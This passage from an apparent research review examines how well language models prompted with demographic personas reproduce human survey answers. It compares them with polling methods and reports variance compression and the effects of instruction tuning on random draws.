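A larger survey would have respondents in more of the profiles, but people with the same profile would still disagree. If 64% of them vote Republican, the best guess is that each of them does, and it is wrong for the other 36%, however precisely the survey measures that share. Their votes may depend on their parents, their friends, what they read or how they feel about a candidate, none of which is in the profile.

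Neruda and colleagues note that supporters of ANO, a centrist populist party in the Czech Republic, come from many different social groups, and that earlier research found political cynicism predicted support for the party better than the standard demographic attributes did. In the United States, *Unpacking the Eye of the Beholder* (2026) compared how different groups evaluate political images, such as pictures of soldiers at the border or an LGBTQ+ rally. Democrats and Republicans with the same demographic profile still evaluated the images differently.

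Misreported votes are unlikely to be the main obstacle to prediction. Models that include party identity predict at least 90% of the same reported votes, so the reports must be fairly consistent with people's political views.

### Can people guess better than a model?

People have knowledge of their society that a statistical model lacks, so they might predict opinions from a demographic profile more accurately. *Can citizens guess how other citizens voted based on demographic characteristics?* (Titelman and Lauderdale, 2021) tested this in Britain in 2019. Each participant judged three profiles of real voters from the 2017 British Election Study, each with ten attributes such as age, education, religion, income and social class. One group of 1,694 people estimated how likely each voter was to have chosen Leave or Remain in the 2016 referendum. Another 1,688 estimated whether each voter had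 chosen Labour or the Conservatives in 2017.

| Correct guesses | Leave or Remain | Labour or Conservative |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate among the profiles | about 50% | about 52% |
| People | 56.3% | 56.4% |
| Logistic regression on the same attributes | 63.4% | 59.7% |

People improved on the base rate by about half as much as the model did. The comparison somewhat favours the model, because the researchers fitted it to the survey that the profiles came from. Even so, the model was wrong about more than a third of the voters.

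On average, participants knew which way different groups leaned. The main exception was that they thought graduates were more likely to have voted Conservative in 2017, when graduates leaned towards Labour. Graduates had leaned Conservative in the past, so some people may not have noticed the change. Participants were no more accurate about people similar to themselves. Those who followed politics at least a little were more accurate than those who hardly followed it.

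Participants were also far too confident. Many said that a voter was 0% or 100% likely to have chosen one side, although the instructions explained that this meant being absolutely sure. Titelman and Lauderdale scored the estimates by the average squared difference between the stated probability and the actual vote, so lower scores are better. Participants scored 0.302 on the referendum and 0.291 on the election, which is worse than the 0.25 they would have scored by answering 50% for every profile.

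### Forecasting elections from population change

Some forecasters have used demographic attributes to predict whole elections instead of individual votes. Kevin Phillips's *The Emerging Republican Majority* (1969) and John Judis and Ruy Teixeira's *The Emerging Democratic Majority* (2002) both argued that growing groups would give one party a lasting advantage. Such a forecast only needs group averages. If group *g* makes up a share *n* of voters and a proportion *p* of the group votes Republican, the Republican share of the total is the sum over all groups:

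*V* = Σ *n*₉ · *p*₉

The forecaster predicts how the size of each group will change and assumes that each group will keep voting the same way.

Calvo and colleagues tested how well demographic attributes would have forecast American presidential elections since 1952. They fitted a model to the voters in one election and applied it to the voters in later elections. This gave the model perfect information about how the electorate would change, which a real forecaster wouldn't have. Even so, its forecasts one election ahead were only about as accurate as assuming that the last result would repeat. Their typical error was 22% larger than if the model had predicted a 50–50 split every time, and they did no better over longer periods. Adding more attributes improved predictions of individual votes within an election but not forecasts of the next one.

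Presidential elections were often close in this period, which made a 50–50 forecast hard to beat. But demographic forecasts also did no better than simple rules in congressional elections, where one party often had a lasting advantage.

The population changes slowly. From one election to the next, the shift in the vote that the model predicted from demographic change was only about an eighth as large as the typical change in the vote. Groups also change how they vote. The predicted probabilities for people with the same attributes had a correlation of 0.82 between one election and the next, falling to 0.72 after five elections.

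For example, according to the election analyst Nate Silver (2025), Latino voters grew from 7% of the electorate in 2012 to 10% in 2024, but the Democratic lead among them fell from 35 points to 8. Multiplying each lead by their share of the electorate shows that they added about 2.5 points to the Democrats' national margin in 2012 and only 0.8 points in 2024. A forecaster who expected the 35-point lead to last would have predicted 3.5 points for 2024.

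Parties also respond to forecasts. After losing the 2012 election, the Republican Party warned in a report that demographic change favoured the Democrats, and it made winning Latino voters a priority. Calvo and colleagues found that party platforms since 1952 have tended to move in the direction expected from demographic change, although the evidence is statistically weak.

Forecasts based on counties were even worse, predicting large swings that never happened. In 2020, a model fitted to county averages implied that giving a degree to every adult whose education had ended with high school would reduce the Republican vote share by 73 percentage points. A model fitted to individuals estimated a reduction of 22 points. The county model probably exaggerated the effect because of the ecological fallacy.

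### Correcting a sample's average

Pollsters routinely use demographic attributes to correct samples that contain too many people from some groups and too few from others. This correction, called weighting, works even when the attributes are poor predictors of individual opinions.

Suppose 40% of a population has a degree, and 60% of graduates and 40% of other people favour a policy. True support is 48%. If graduates are more willing to answer surveys and make up 60% of the sample, the poll will show 52% support, a false majority. The pollster can correct this by giving each graduate a weight of two-thirds (40 / 60) and everyone else a weight of 1.5 (60 / 40), which brings the result back to 48%.

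Education explains only about 4% of the variance in this example, but adjusting for it removes all of the error in the average. The adjustment only requires knowing how many graduates oppose the policy, which the survey measures directly, whereas predicting individual opinions requires knowing which graduates oppose it. The pollster also measures how each group thinks now, while a forecaster has to assume that the group will think the same way years later.

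Weighting works only if, among both graduates and non-graduates, the people who answer the survey have similar opinions to those who don't. If supporters of the policy are more willing to respond within both groups, the weighted average will still be too high. Pollsters therefore often weight by political attributes as well. The samples in Titelman and Lauderdale's experiments had weights for past votes as well as demographic attributes.

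Simple weighting becomes unreliable when pollsters cross many attributes, because some profiles have few respondents or none. Multilevel regression with poststratification addresses this problem. The pollster fits a regression that predicts opinion from demographic attributes and usually place, which gives an estimate for every profile, including those with no respondents. The pollster then multiplies each estimate by the number of people in the population with that profile and adds up the results, as in a demographic forecast.

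The "multilevel" part means that estimates for small groups also use data from similar people. Suppose that three of the four respondents with a certain profile favour a policy, but the regression predicts 50% support from their separate attributes. If true support among people with such profiles typically differs from the prediction by about 10 points, the four respondents should get only about 14% of the weight. The estimate is then 53%, instead of the 75% found among the four respondents.

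This method can produce good estimates for small areas. YouGov reported that its model for the 2024 British general election predicted the right winner in 92% of constituencies. The model also used past votes and information about each constituency, so its accuracy was only partly due to demographic attributes. Predicting a constituency's winner is also easier than predicting one person's vote, because errors about individual voters in opposite directions cancel out.

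With this method, the analyst must still specify or discover which interactions matter, as Neruda and colleagues point out, and the number of possibilities grows quickly as attributes are added. Ten attributes can form 45 pairs and 120 groups of three. The pollster also needs to know how many people in the population have each full combination of attributes, but a census may not record attributes such as religion, or may publish them only separately from the others.

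## How a model turns a demographic profile into an answer

A pollster using multilevel regression must first interview people to estimate how each attribute relates to opinion. In silicon sampling, the researcher supplies only a demographic profile, and the language model generates an answer from patterns in its training text. *Out of One, Many* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2022) introduced the method, and most later work follows the same steps.

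### From a profile to a percentage

The researcher first chooses profiles. If the profiles are copied from real survey respondents, the researcher can compare each simulated person with a real one. Chapala, Mironov and Deng (2025), in *Mitigating Social Desirability Bias in Random Silicon Sampling*, instead drew each attribute separately from its distribution among American respondents. Their simulated population has the right shares of conservatives and of strong Democrats, but too many people who are both.

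A program then turns each profile into a persona prompt, usually by inserting the attributes into fixed sentences. One example in *Silicon sampling answers with country-level assumptions, not individual attitudes* (Wang, 2026) is a first-person description of a married 52-year-old woman who lives in a big German city and has an upper secondary education, paid work and a household income in the sixth of ten bands. Such templates can distort the attributes. In one experiment, Argyle and colleagues described everyone aged 40 to 60 as "old" and everyone earning between $15,000 and $50,000 as "poor".

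The prompt continues with a survey question and the permitted answers. Most researchers ask each question separately, so a simulated person's answer to one question can't influence their answer to another. Suppose half the people with a certain profile favour both higher taxes and higher spending, and the other half oppose both. A model could correctly estimate 50% support for each policy and still produce a sample in which half the simulated people favour only one of the two. Kumagae and Kaneko allowed for this by including up to three of the simulated person's earlier answers in each prompt.

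Researchers can read the answer in two ways. One uses the probabilities the model assigns to possible next words. Argyle and colleagues ended their prompts with an unfinished sentence about whom the person had voted for in 2016. They added up the probabilities of words that meant Trump, did the same for Clinton, and rescaled the two totals to sum to 100%. If the totals were 30% for Trump and 10% for Clinton, the prediction would be 75% Trump and 25% Clinton.

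The other way is to have the model write an answer and extract a number or phrase from it. A setting called temperature (*T*) controls how random the answer is. The program raises each probability to the power 1/*T* and rescales the results to sum to 100%. At a temperature of 0.7, which both Argyle and colleagues and Wang used, if there are two possible answers, a 75% chance of one becomes 83%. At temperatures close to zero, the model almost always gives its most likely answer. Researchers usually discard answers that don't fit the required format. In one of Wang's four main conditions, this removed 23% of the answers, and the remaining answers were too unrepresentative to use.

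Finally, the researcher repeats this for every profile and question and calculates averages or percentages. For each combination of model and prompt style, Wang simulated 685 people in each of 30 countries and asked each one 42 questions, producing about 863,000 answers.

### GPT-3 and American votes

Argyle and colleagues proposed that a language model given suitable backstories could reproduce the distribution of answers in many human subgroups. They called this property algorithmic fidelity and tested it in OpenAI's GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters. In their best-known test, the model predicted how respondents in the American National Election Studies had voted for president.

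Each backstory had up to ten elements: race, sex, age, state, church attendance, party, ideology, interest in politics, whether the person discussed politics, and how seeing the American flag made them feel. The table shows how often GPT-3 gave the higher probability to the candidate the person had reported voting for.

| Agreement with the reported vote | 2012 | 2016 | 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All respondents | 85% | 87% | 89% |
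| Strong partisans | 97% | 97% | 97% |
| Weak partisans | 74% | 74% | 82% |
| Independents who lean to neither party | 59% | 62% | 53% |

Predicting the votes of strong partisans takes little more than knowing each candidate's party. Independents' votes are harder to predict, and GPT-3's predictions of their 2020 votes were right hardly more often than would be expected by chance. Its overall accuracy was a little below the 90% or more that statistical models usually reach with party identity and five demographic attributes. Unlike GPT-3, those models had been trained on other respondents' votes in the same survey.

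Argyle and colleagues also removed parts of the backstory to see which mattered. GPT-3 could predict votes from a person's party or ideology, but party worked better. When both were removed, the eight remaining elements together still gave better predictions than any one of them alone, so the model was combining information. Those eight included patriotism and interest in politics, which are not demographic. Including some elements, such as the person's state, slightly reduced accuracy.

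The results for 2012 to 2020 therefore show that a language model can predict a person's vote from their party and ideology. They are much weaker evidence that it can predict opinions in general from demographic attributes.

### The limit set by the attributes

A persona prompt can help only as much as its attributes are related to the answer. In *Quantifying the Persona Effect in LLM Simulations*, Hu and Collier (2024) measured this limit before testing any models. They used ten datasets in which people had rated short texts for qualities such as toxicity, politeness or irony. For each dataset, they fitted a regression that separated differences between the texts from differences between the raters.

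The raters' recorded attributes explained between 0.5% and 10.6% of the variance in the ratings, and differences between the texts explained up to about 70%. For comparison, Hu and Collier ran a similar regression on the presidential vote in the 2012 American National Election Studies, where the recorded attributes, including political attitudes and behaviour, explained 72% of the variance. Basic demographic attributes alone explain only about 13% of the variance in American votes, so most of the 72% must come from the other information.

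Hu and Collier then had several models predict individual ratings in four of the datasets, with and without a description of the rater. The descriptions helped only a little. Raters' attributes could explain about 9% of the variance in irony ratings, but including them in the prompt raised the share that the models explained by only about one percentage point on average.

For one set of toxicity ratings, the descriptions reduced the average error by 0.22 points on a five-point scale but left the share of variance explained almost unchanged. The models' predictions were closer to the right level, but they separated high ratings from low ones only about as well as before. The descriptions helped most when raters disagreed often but only by a point or so. When raters were far apart, the predictions rarely changed enough to reflect the difference.

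In a final experiment, Hu and Collier used 21 survey questions from 2012, 600 respondents and two versions of the persona prompt. For each of the 42 combinations of question and prompt, they compared the share of variance in respondents' answers that a regression on the attributes explained with the share that a model's answers explained. The two shares rose together roughly in a straight line. One of the best models, with 70 billion parameters, explained about 81% as much variance as the regression. When the regression explained less than 10% of the variance, the models often explained none.

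No model did better than the regression overall. The comparison favours the regression, because the researchers fitted it to real answers to the same questions, while the models had only the prompt. But this kind of regression ignores interactions between attributes, so a model that captured them could in principle have beaten it.

If the same relation holds for the vote, even a good model given only the basic demographic attributes would explain about a tenth of the variance. Based on Hu and Collier's results, researchers can use existing survey data to check how much the planned attributes explain before running a simulation. If they explain very little, a persona prompt with those attributes is unlikely to help.

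### Removing party and ideology from the profile

Chapala and colleagues tested how much political attributes contribute to simulated averages. They gave GPT-4.1-mini, an OpenAI model from 2025, ten questions from the 2020 American National Election Studies on topics such as refugees, gun regulation and health insurance. The full profile contained race, age, sex, church attendance, party, ideology, political interest and how often the person discussed politics.

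They compared the simulated and human answers using the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 when two distributions are identical and 1 when they have no answers in common. To make these values easier to interpret, the last column of the table shows how large a majority in the simulated sample would produce the same divergence on a yes-or-no question that divides real people evenly.

| Profile in the prompt | Average divergence from human answers | Equivalent simulated majority |
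|---|---|---|
| Full profile | 0.090 | 83% |
| Without ideology | 0.098 | 84% |
| Without ideology or party | 0.186 | 94% |
| No profile | 0.265 | 98% |

Removing ideology from the profile makes little difference if party remains, probably because party conveys much of the same information. Removing both doubles the divergence, which erases a little over half of the improvement from the profile.

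The remaining attributes also bring the overall distribution closer to the human one, but they don't make each simulated subgroup resemble its human counterpart. When Chapala and colleagues tested each attribute separately, only party and ideology clearly improved the match between subgroups. Every other attribute improved it by less than about a tenth as much. A simulated sample could therefore have a fairly accurate overall average but mostly wrong differences between, say, older and younger people.

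### Adding a country name

The American tests don't show whether nationality works as well as party. Wang tested this using 42 questions from the eleventh round of the European Social Survey, which covers 30 countries. The questions covered trust, immigration, health, religion, happiness and other topics. The models were Qwen 2.5-7B, from the Chinese company Alibaba, and Llama 3.1-8B, from the American company Meta. Each simulated person had a backstory based on up to 20 attributes of a real respondent.

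For each question, Wang calculated the average simulated answer in each of the 30 countries and correlated these averages with the real ones. This correlation can be high even if the simulated averages are consistently too high or too low. The table gives the median correlation across the 42 questions for Qwen, which did better than Llama.

| Information in the prompt | Median correlation with real country averages |
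|---|---|
| Sex, age and birth year | −0.03 |
| Sex, age, birth year and country | 0.52 |
| Country only | 0.52 |
| Full profile | 0.44 |
| Full profile without country or region | 0.34 |

The country name alone did as well as any of these profiles, and further detail did not consistently improve the results. Adding education, occupation and income lowered the correlation, almost entirely because of income. Including the person's income in the prompt worsened the results even for questions about income.

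The profile without a country name still had a correlation of 0.34 because the other attributes hint at where people live. For example, countries differ in education levels and in how many people are married or retired. A simple classifier identified the right country from these backstories 29% of the time, compared with 3% by chance.

A correlation calculated across all questions and countries at once was much higher, at 0.82, but it is misleading because the questions use different scales. Some run from 0 to 10 and others from 1 to 4. Simulated and real averages are both higher on the longer scales, which produces a strong correlation even if the simulation captures no differences between countries. Published correlations that combine questions this way can therefore make a simulation look much more accurate than it is.

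### Giving people the wrong country

Wang also gave every simulated person the wrong country and left the rest of the profile unchanged. If the model used the country's name, the simulated averages should have moved away from those of the respondents' real country; otherwise, they should have stayed the same.

The wrong name moved the averages away from those of the respondents' real countries. On questions where higher numbers meant more of whatever the question asked about, the median correlation with the real countries' averages was 0.56 with the correct name, 0.40 with no name and 0.34 with the wrong one. The model was therefore using the name, although the difference between no name and a wrong name was only just statistically significant.

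However, naming the wrong country did not make the simulated people answer entirely like its residents. Their average answers matched that country's hardly any better than the real country's, probably because the rest of the profile still fit a different country.

The test can't show what kind of information the model uses when it is given a country's name. The model may have learned survey results for that country, or only what people commonly say about it. These can differ, since people around the world often share a view of a nation that doesn't match how its residents describe themselves. Wang found that the simulations did well on trust in institutions and life satisfaction, which people often write about when comparing countries, and worse on how safe people feel walking alone after dark. This fits the idea that the model relies on what people say about a country, but Wang suggested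 that explanation only after seeing the results.

### Rankings reversed by unlabelled scales

On 11 of the 42 questions, the simulation tended to rank countries backwards. The correlation was lowest, at −0.82, on whether gay men and lesbians should be free to live as they wish. These results don't necessarily mean that the model had badly mistaken ideas about which countries are tolerant.

The main cause was the answer scale. In the European Social Survey, 1 means "agree strongly" on this question and 5 means "disagree strongly", so the real average is low in tolerant countries. Human respondents see a card that explains the numbers, but on most questions the model received only a range such as "1–5". If it treated higher numbers as more agreement, it would give tolerant countries high averages and reverse the ranking. Ten of the 11 reversed rankings were on questions whose scales ran in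 this unexpected direction.

Wang tested this explanation by repeating 22 of the questions with both ends of the scale labeled in words. The median correlation for the full profile roughly doubled, from about 0.32 to 0.65. Adding the country name, which had made the rankings worse on questions with reversed scales when the labels were missing, now improved them on eight of the ten reversed questions in the main comparison. Llama showed the same pattern.

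The original results therefore understate what the models could do with a properly explained scale. Leaving a scale unlabelled can make a model appear to be wrong about other countries, so two studies of the same model could reach opposite conclusions about its knowledge of Europe only because one of them labelled its scales.

### Matching individuals within a country

A simulated person from the right country may still have little in common with the respondent whose profile they share. To check for this, Wang correlated simulated and real answers among people in the same country. The median correlation was no higher than 0.028 in any of the four main conditions, so the simulated answers explained less than 0.1% of the variance in the real ones.

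For comparison, a regression that used age, sex, education, income and left-right position had a median correlation of 0.210 with people's real answers. Demographic attributes alone would do a little worse, because left-right position is a political attribute. The regression explained only about 4% of the variance, but that was still far more than the models explained. That 4% is also in the range where Hu and Collier's models often explained nothing.

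The regression was trained on real answers to these questions, so it is a demanding comparison. But the models missed even strong relations. For how people felt about their household's income, the regression's correlation was 0.47 and Qwen's was −0.15. The unlabelled scale probably contributed to the negative sign. Labelling the scales raised Qwen's median correlation on the 22 questions from 0.010 to 0.079 and was the only change in the experiment that clearly helped.

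When Wang ran the same simulation twice, about 95% of the variance between simulated people in the same country was random variation between runs. Averaging many answers from each simulated person would remove this noise and, by the correction for unreliable measurements described earlier, might raise the correlation from 0.028 to about 0.13. That is still well below 0.21, so randomness is only part of the problem.

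Accurate simulated averages for a country did not guarantee accurate predictions for individuals there. Across the 42 questions, the simulated averages correlated with the real ones at 0.91 for Switzerland and 0.75 for Israel, but the correlation with individual answers was 0.014 in Switzerland and 0.077 in Israel. Choosing a country for individual predictions because its averages look accurate would be a version of the ecological fallacy.

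A simulation can also match individuals because their profiles already contain the answer. An early version of Wang's backstories stated how many people the respondent could discuss personal matters with, and one of the survey questions asked for the same number. Simulated and real answers to that question had a correlation of 0.85 with the sentence and 0.04 without it. Wang removed seven attributes that overlapped with the questions.

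### A simple average of neighbouring countries

A researcher who wants to know a country's average opinion may already have survey data from nearby countries. Wang predicted each country's averages from its neighbours' real averages, without using a language model.

The neighbours' average ranked countries slightly better than the full-profile simulation, with a median correlation of 0.55 compared with 0.44. The simulation that used only the country name ranked them about as well as the neighbours' average, at 0.52. The neighbours' average was far more accurate about the level of the answers, with a typical error of 5.6% of the scale's length compared with 18%, or about 0.6 points instead of 1.8 on a scale from 0 to 10. It had the smaller error on 41 of the 42 questions.

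The model's answers differed too little between countries and were too high on average in all 30. Labelled scales might reduce these errors, but reversed scales can't explain all of them, because the neighbours also did better than the model on nearly every question with an ordinary scale.

This comparison is fair only when the neighbouring countries have been surveyed on the same question. A simulation can give an answer on any topic, including one that no survey has covered. But without real answers, the researcher can't check whether it is one of the topics the model gets backwards.

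### How much the prompt and settings matter

Scale labels are one of many choices that can change the result. In *The threat of analytic flexibility in using large language models to simulate human data* (2025), Cummins compared 252 combinations of model, temperature or reasoning effort, demographic detail and ways of grouping the questions, using data from 85 people who had answered two psychological questionnaires. Combinations that did well on one measure, such as ranking the participants correctly, often did badly on another, such as matching the overall distribution of answers.

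Cummins then revisited an experiment by Argyle and colleagues, who had used GPT-3 to predict one fact about a person from the others. The experiment tested whether simulated attributes and opinions were related in the same way as real ones. Across 66 alternative set-ups, the correlation between the human and simulated patterns ranged from 0.23 to 0.84. A researcher could therefore report a poor match or a very good one, depending on choices that all seem reasonable in advance.

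Small changes to the profile's wording may matter less. When Hu and Collier reordered the attributes and paraphrased the descriptions, the results hardly changed. But the format of the prompt can still have an effect. *The Prompt Makes the Person(a)* (Lutz, Sen and colleagues, 2025) compared several formats across five models and 15 demographic groups. Presenting the profile as an interview, or suggesting a person's group through their name, tended to reduce stereotypes and bring the answers closer to human ones.

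Survey techniques that work on people can fail on language models. Chapala and colleagues found that all three models they tested gave socially approved answers too often on average, such as favouring more government help with health insurance. Survey researchers often reassure respondents that nobody will judge them, which can make people more honest. A similar message made the problem worse in GPT-4.1-mini, raising the average divergence from human answers by 0.043.

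Two of the three models did better when the prompt asked what "this respondent" would think than when it addressed the model as the respondent. The divergence fell by 0.039 for Llama 3.1-8B, the smallest model, but the smaller improvement for GPT-4.1-mini could have been due to the choice of questions. In Wang's European data, the same change made no detectable difference to how well Qwen matched individuals. No single wording seems to work for every model and purpose, so researchers need to test their prompts against human answers before relying on them.

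### Results from small models and larger ones

Wang's models are small by current standards, and larger ones usually simulate people better. *SimBench* (2025), a collection of tests that compare simulated and human answers, found that scores generally rose with the number of parameters, although even the best models did poorly. Hu and Collier's models with 7 or 13 billion parameters also did much worse than those with 70 billion. But in tests by Lutz and colleagues, a model with 7 billion parameters did better than one with 70 billion.

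Newer models also have trouble reproducing whole sets of answers. Kumagae and Kaneko tried giving a model all of a simulated person's earlier answers, using more reasoning, and switching to larger models such as GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. These changes sometimes brought the results close to those of their crude generator, which drew each answer independently. But no model in any setting they tried did as well as a generator that also reproduced the correlations between pairs of questions. Both generators were fitted to the human answers.

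The reversed rankings are the result least likely to carry over to other studies, because labelling the scale largely prevents them. Larger models may also estimate national averages more accurately, and models with better knowledge of each country might benefit from details that made Qwen less accurate. Wang used only English prompts and did not name the parties that people supported, which may have further reduced the models' accuracy.

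Matching individuals is more likely to remain difficult. If a few attributes explain only about 4% of the variance within a country, a larger model can't get much more from them unless it finds complex relations that the regression missed. This is consistent with the American results from Park and colleagues, whose model barely beat the base rate when given only demographic profiles.

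## Why simulated groups vary too little

If demographic attributes explain only a few percent of the variance in people's answers, a language model has little information to distinguish people with similar profiles, so its most accurate guess is the same answer for all of them. A sample of these guesses shows variance compression, meaning that it contains much less disagreement than the population it represents.

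### Giving everyone the majority answer

In the 60/40 example, 60% of group A and 40% of group B favour a policy. Suppose a simulator answers "yes" for every member of group A and "no" for every member of group B. It correctly puts overall support at 50%, and it is right about 60% of individuals, the best possible result with only the group label. But all the simulated members of each group agree with each other. The within-group variance falls from 0.24 to zero, the between-group variance rises from 0.01 to 0.25, and the label explains 100% of the variance instead of 4%. Someone who saw only the simulated answers would conclude that the two groups are completely opposed.

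The total variance is 0.25 for both the real and the simulated answers, so comparing the overall spread wouldn't reveal the error. It would if both groups had the same majority answer. If 90% of one group and 70% of the other are in favour, the simulator answers "yes" for everyone, so overall support rises from 80% to 100% and the total variance falls from 0.16 to zero. This erases the difference between the groups, which the same rule exaggerates when their majorities disagree.

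On a numerical scale, the equivalent is to give each person the average answer of people with the same profile. If the profile explains 4% of the variance in human answers, the simulated answers have only 4% of that variance, and their standard deviation is √0.04, or 20%, of the human one. A smaller reduction in spread also makes groups look more distinct. Halving the standard deviation within each group, while leaving the group averages unchanged, would raise the share of variance explained by the profile from 4% to 14%.

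To draw a realistic sample from a regression, a statistician adds random variation to each prediction to account for what the regression leaves unexplained. A language model would similarly have to vary its answers for people with the same profile, in the same proportions as real people with that profile.

### How much spread is lost

Political scientists noticed the problem in 2023, when they had ChatGPT 3.5 Turbo answer as 7,530 respondents from the 2016 and 2020 American National Election Studies. Each prompt gave a respondent's party and ideology as well as demographic attributes such as age, race and income. The model rated groups such as Muslims, immigrants and Republicans on a "feeling thermometer" from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm), and the researchers collected 30 sets of ratings for each respondent.

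The average simulated ratings were each within one standard deviation of the human average, and the model ranked the groups in much the same order as people did. But on some questions, especially those about racial and religious groups, the simulated ratings varied far less than the human ones. The model also exaggerated the differences between parties. Simulated Democrats rated liberals higher and conservatives lower than real Democrats did, and errors of this kind were 10 to 20 points.

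These errors could mislead someone planning a survey. The researchers calculated how many party supporters a survey would need to detect how much the gap between Americans' warmth toward their own party and toward the other had grown since 2012. In the human data, the gap had grown by 7.8 points, with a standard deviation of 31.4. In the simulated data, it had grown by 12.5 points, with a standard deviation of only 16.1. For a 99% chance of detecting the change, a survey would need 33 respondents if planned from the simulated data, but about 300 if planned from the human data. A survey of 33 real people would detect the actual change less than a third of the time.

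Newer models have not solved the problem. In *The conditional superiority of fast silicon sampling*, Lam, Voo and Ma (2026) used GPT-5.4, an OpenAI model from March 2026, to simulate the 2,012 Singaporean respondents in the seventh wave of the World Values Survey. Each profile had 14 attributes, including religion, ethnicity and the language spoken at home. For each person, the model answered 27 questions 30 times. Eight were about the effects of immigration, and 19 were about how justifiable various acts are, from 1 (never) to 10 (always).

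The simulated means differed from the human means by about 0.4 standard deviations on average, but the loss of spread was much more severe. Simulated answers varied less than human answers on all 27 questions, and their standard deviation averaged only 24% of the human figure. For a question at that average, the variance is only about 6% of the human figure (0.24²). Asking all the questions in one prompt instead of several made almost no difference (23%).

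| Is it justifiable? | Human average | Simulated average | Human standard deviation | Simulated standard deviation | Variance retained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Homosexuality | 3.38 | 5.05 | 2.99 | 2.08 | 48% |
| Sex before marriage | 3.96 | 4.63 | 2.99 | 1.68 | 32% |
| Divorce | 4.14 | 6.02 | 2.86 | 1.24 | 19% |
| Abortion | 3.22 | 3.80 | 2.70 | 1.09 | 16% |
| Death penalty | 4.70 | 5.39 | 2.99 | 0.64 | 5% |
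| Benefits fraud | 2.51 | 1.00 | 2.20 | 0.00 | 0% |

On eight of the questions, the simulated answers did not vary. Most of these were about acts that nearly everyone condemns, such as theft and terrorism, so the model missed only a small minority. But real Singaporeans disagreed considerably about benefits fraud, while every simulated one said that it is never justifiable. Every simulated Singaporean also agreed that immigration gives people from poor countries a better life, but many real ones did not.

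The model's answers kept far more of the real spread of opinion on homosexuality than on any other topic. Lam and colleagues suggest that the model treats homosexuality as the one moral issue on which Singapore is openly divided. Yet Singaporeans were just as divided over the death penalty, where the model kept only 5% of the variance. Including religion in the profiles may also explain the difference. If the model gave Christians and Muslims one answer about homosexuality and non-religious people another, the total spread would be fairly large even if nobody disagreed within each group. Lam and colleagues measured only the total spread, so their results can't show whether this happened.

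Some of the spread in human answers is random error, which a simulation need not reproduce, but this can't explain most of the loss. Even if half the variance in human answers were error, the standard deviation of people's settled views would still be 71% of the recorded figure, about three times what the simulation kept.

The 24% is much closer to 20%, which is what would remain if the profile explained 4% of the variance and the model gave everyone the average answer for their profile. The similarity may be a coincidence, since many of the simulated averages were wrong. But we would expect a model that makes a single best guess for each profile to lose about this much variation.

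Compression can also shrink the differences between groups. In the European simulations described earlier, country averages were too close together, and Jang and colleagues cite research in which the variance between groups collapsed. Simulated groups may therefore look too distinct on one topic and too alike on another.

### Training a model to give one best answer

A language model first learns to predict the next word in a large collection of text. In later training stages, called instruction tuning, it learns to follow instructions and to produce answers that people or automatic checks rate highly.

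Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson (2024), in *Large language models that replace human participants can harmfully misportray and flatten*, argue that the first stage already discourages variety because it rewards the model for producing likely text. The usual scoring rule doesn't quite work this way. It penalises the model by the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the word that actually came next. Suppose 60% of texts about a group continue with "yes" and 40% with "no". If the model gives "yes" a probability *p*, its average penalty is:

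−0.6 ln(*p*) − 0.4 ln(1 − *p*)

If 60% of people would answer "yes" to a question, a language model's average penalty in pretraining is lowest, at 0.67, when it gives "yes" a probability of 0.6. A model that is 99% sure of "yes" has a penalty of 1.85. The scoring rule therefore discourages false unanimity, though pretraining can still produce the wrong proportions because the people who write online are not a representative sample.

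Instruction tuning can make a model's answers less varied. Suppose 60% of group A would answer "yes" to a question and 40% would answer "no", and training rewards a model whenever its answer matches that of a random member of the group. A model that always answers "yes" earns the reward 60% of the time, while one that answers "yes" 60% of the time and "no" 40% of the time earns it only 52% of the time (0.6² + 0.4²). Training that scores one answer at a time therefore favours always giving the most popular answer.

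Jang and colleagues tested whether instruction tuning makes models worse at producing varied answers. They gave models a distribution, such as a 70% chance of A and a 30% chance of B, and asked for one random draw. They repeated this 200 times for each of five distributions. They measured error by total variation distance, the share of answers that would have to change for the results to match the target. A model that always answers A when the target is 70% A has a distance of 0.30.

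| Model | Average distance before instruction tuning | Average distance after |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.19 | 0.34 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.20 | 0.45 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.20 | 0.54 |

The developers of OLMo 2 released a version of the model from every stage of training, so its distance can be measured after each one. The distance rose from 0.24 after the first stage to 0.32 after training on example answers, 0.41 after training on comparisons between better and worse answers, and 0.44 after a final stage with automatically checked rewards. Extra training alone does not seem to explain the increase, because a version of Qwen given a lot of further training on computer code, but no instruction tuning, had a distance of only 0.17.

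The models in the table received different prompts before and after tuning, because untuned models need a few worked examples to do the task. To rule out this difference as an explanation, Jang and colleagues kept the prompt the same and added different amounts of the change that instruction tuning makes to a model's weights. For Qwen, the distance rose from 0.20 with none of the change to 0.29 with half of it, 0.46 with all of it, and 0.52 with 125% of it.

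This is strong evidence that instruction tuning makes small models worse at random draws. Tuning isn't the only cause of poor draws, since the untuned models also failed on two of the five distributions. The experiment used made-up probabilities rather than opinions and compared only models with seven or eight billion parameters.

### Describing a distribution without drawing from it

A tuned model may have learned how opinions are divided even if its separate answers don't show it. When Jang and colleagues asked GPT-4o to choose between A and B with a 70% chance of A, it chose A all 200 times. When they gave B the 70% chance instead, it chose B all 200 times. It evidently used the percentages, but only to pick the more likely option.

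GPT-4o matched target distributions much more closely when it could give the whole distribution in one response. Across five distributions, separate draws had an average distance of 0.52 from the target, compared with 0.03 when the model listed 20 draws at once or stated the probabilities. In a list, the model can balance later items against earlier ones. The 20 items came in nearly the same order each time, so the model was constructing a suitable list rather than drawing at random. When asked for a "list" of one item, it did as badly as it had with separate draws.

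Instructions on how to make a random draw didn't solve the problem. In one version, the model was told to generate a random number between 0 and 1, then answer A if the number was below 0.7. All of its numbers were between 0.23 and 0.65, so it always answered A. Whole numbers were skewed too. When asked for a random one from 1 to 100, the model gave 42 in 78% of calls, and when told not to pick 42, it gave 37 in 52% of calls.

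A model can easily state probabilities that are already in its prompt, so the more important test used real opinions. Jang and colleagues took 100 questions with five possible answers from Pew Research Center surveys. They first followed the usual silicon-sampling procedure, in which GPT-4o answered each question as 100 personas, and the combined answers differed from the real results by an average distance of 0.46. When they instead asked the model once per question, without personas, how the American population would answer, the average distance fell to 0.22.

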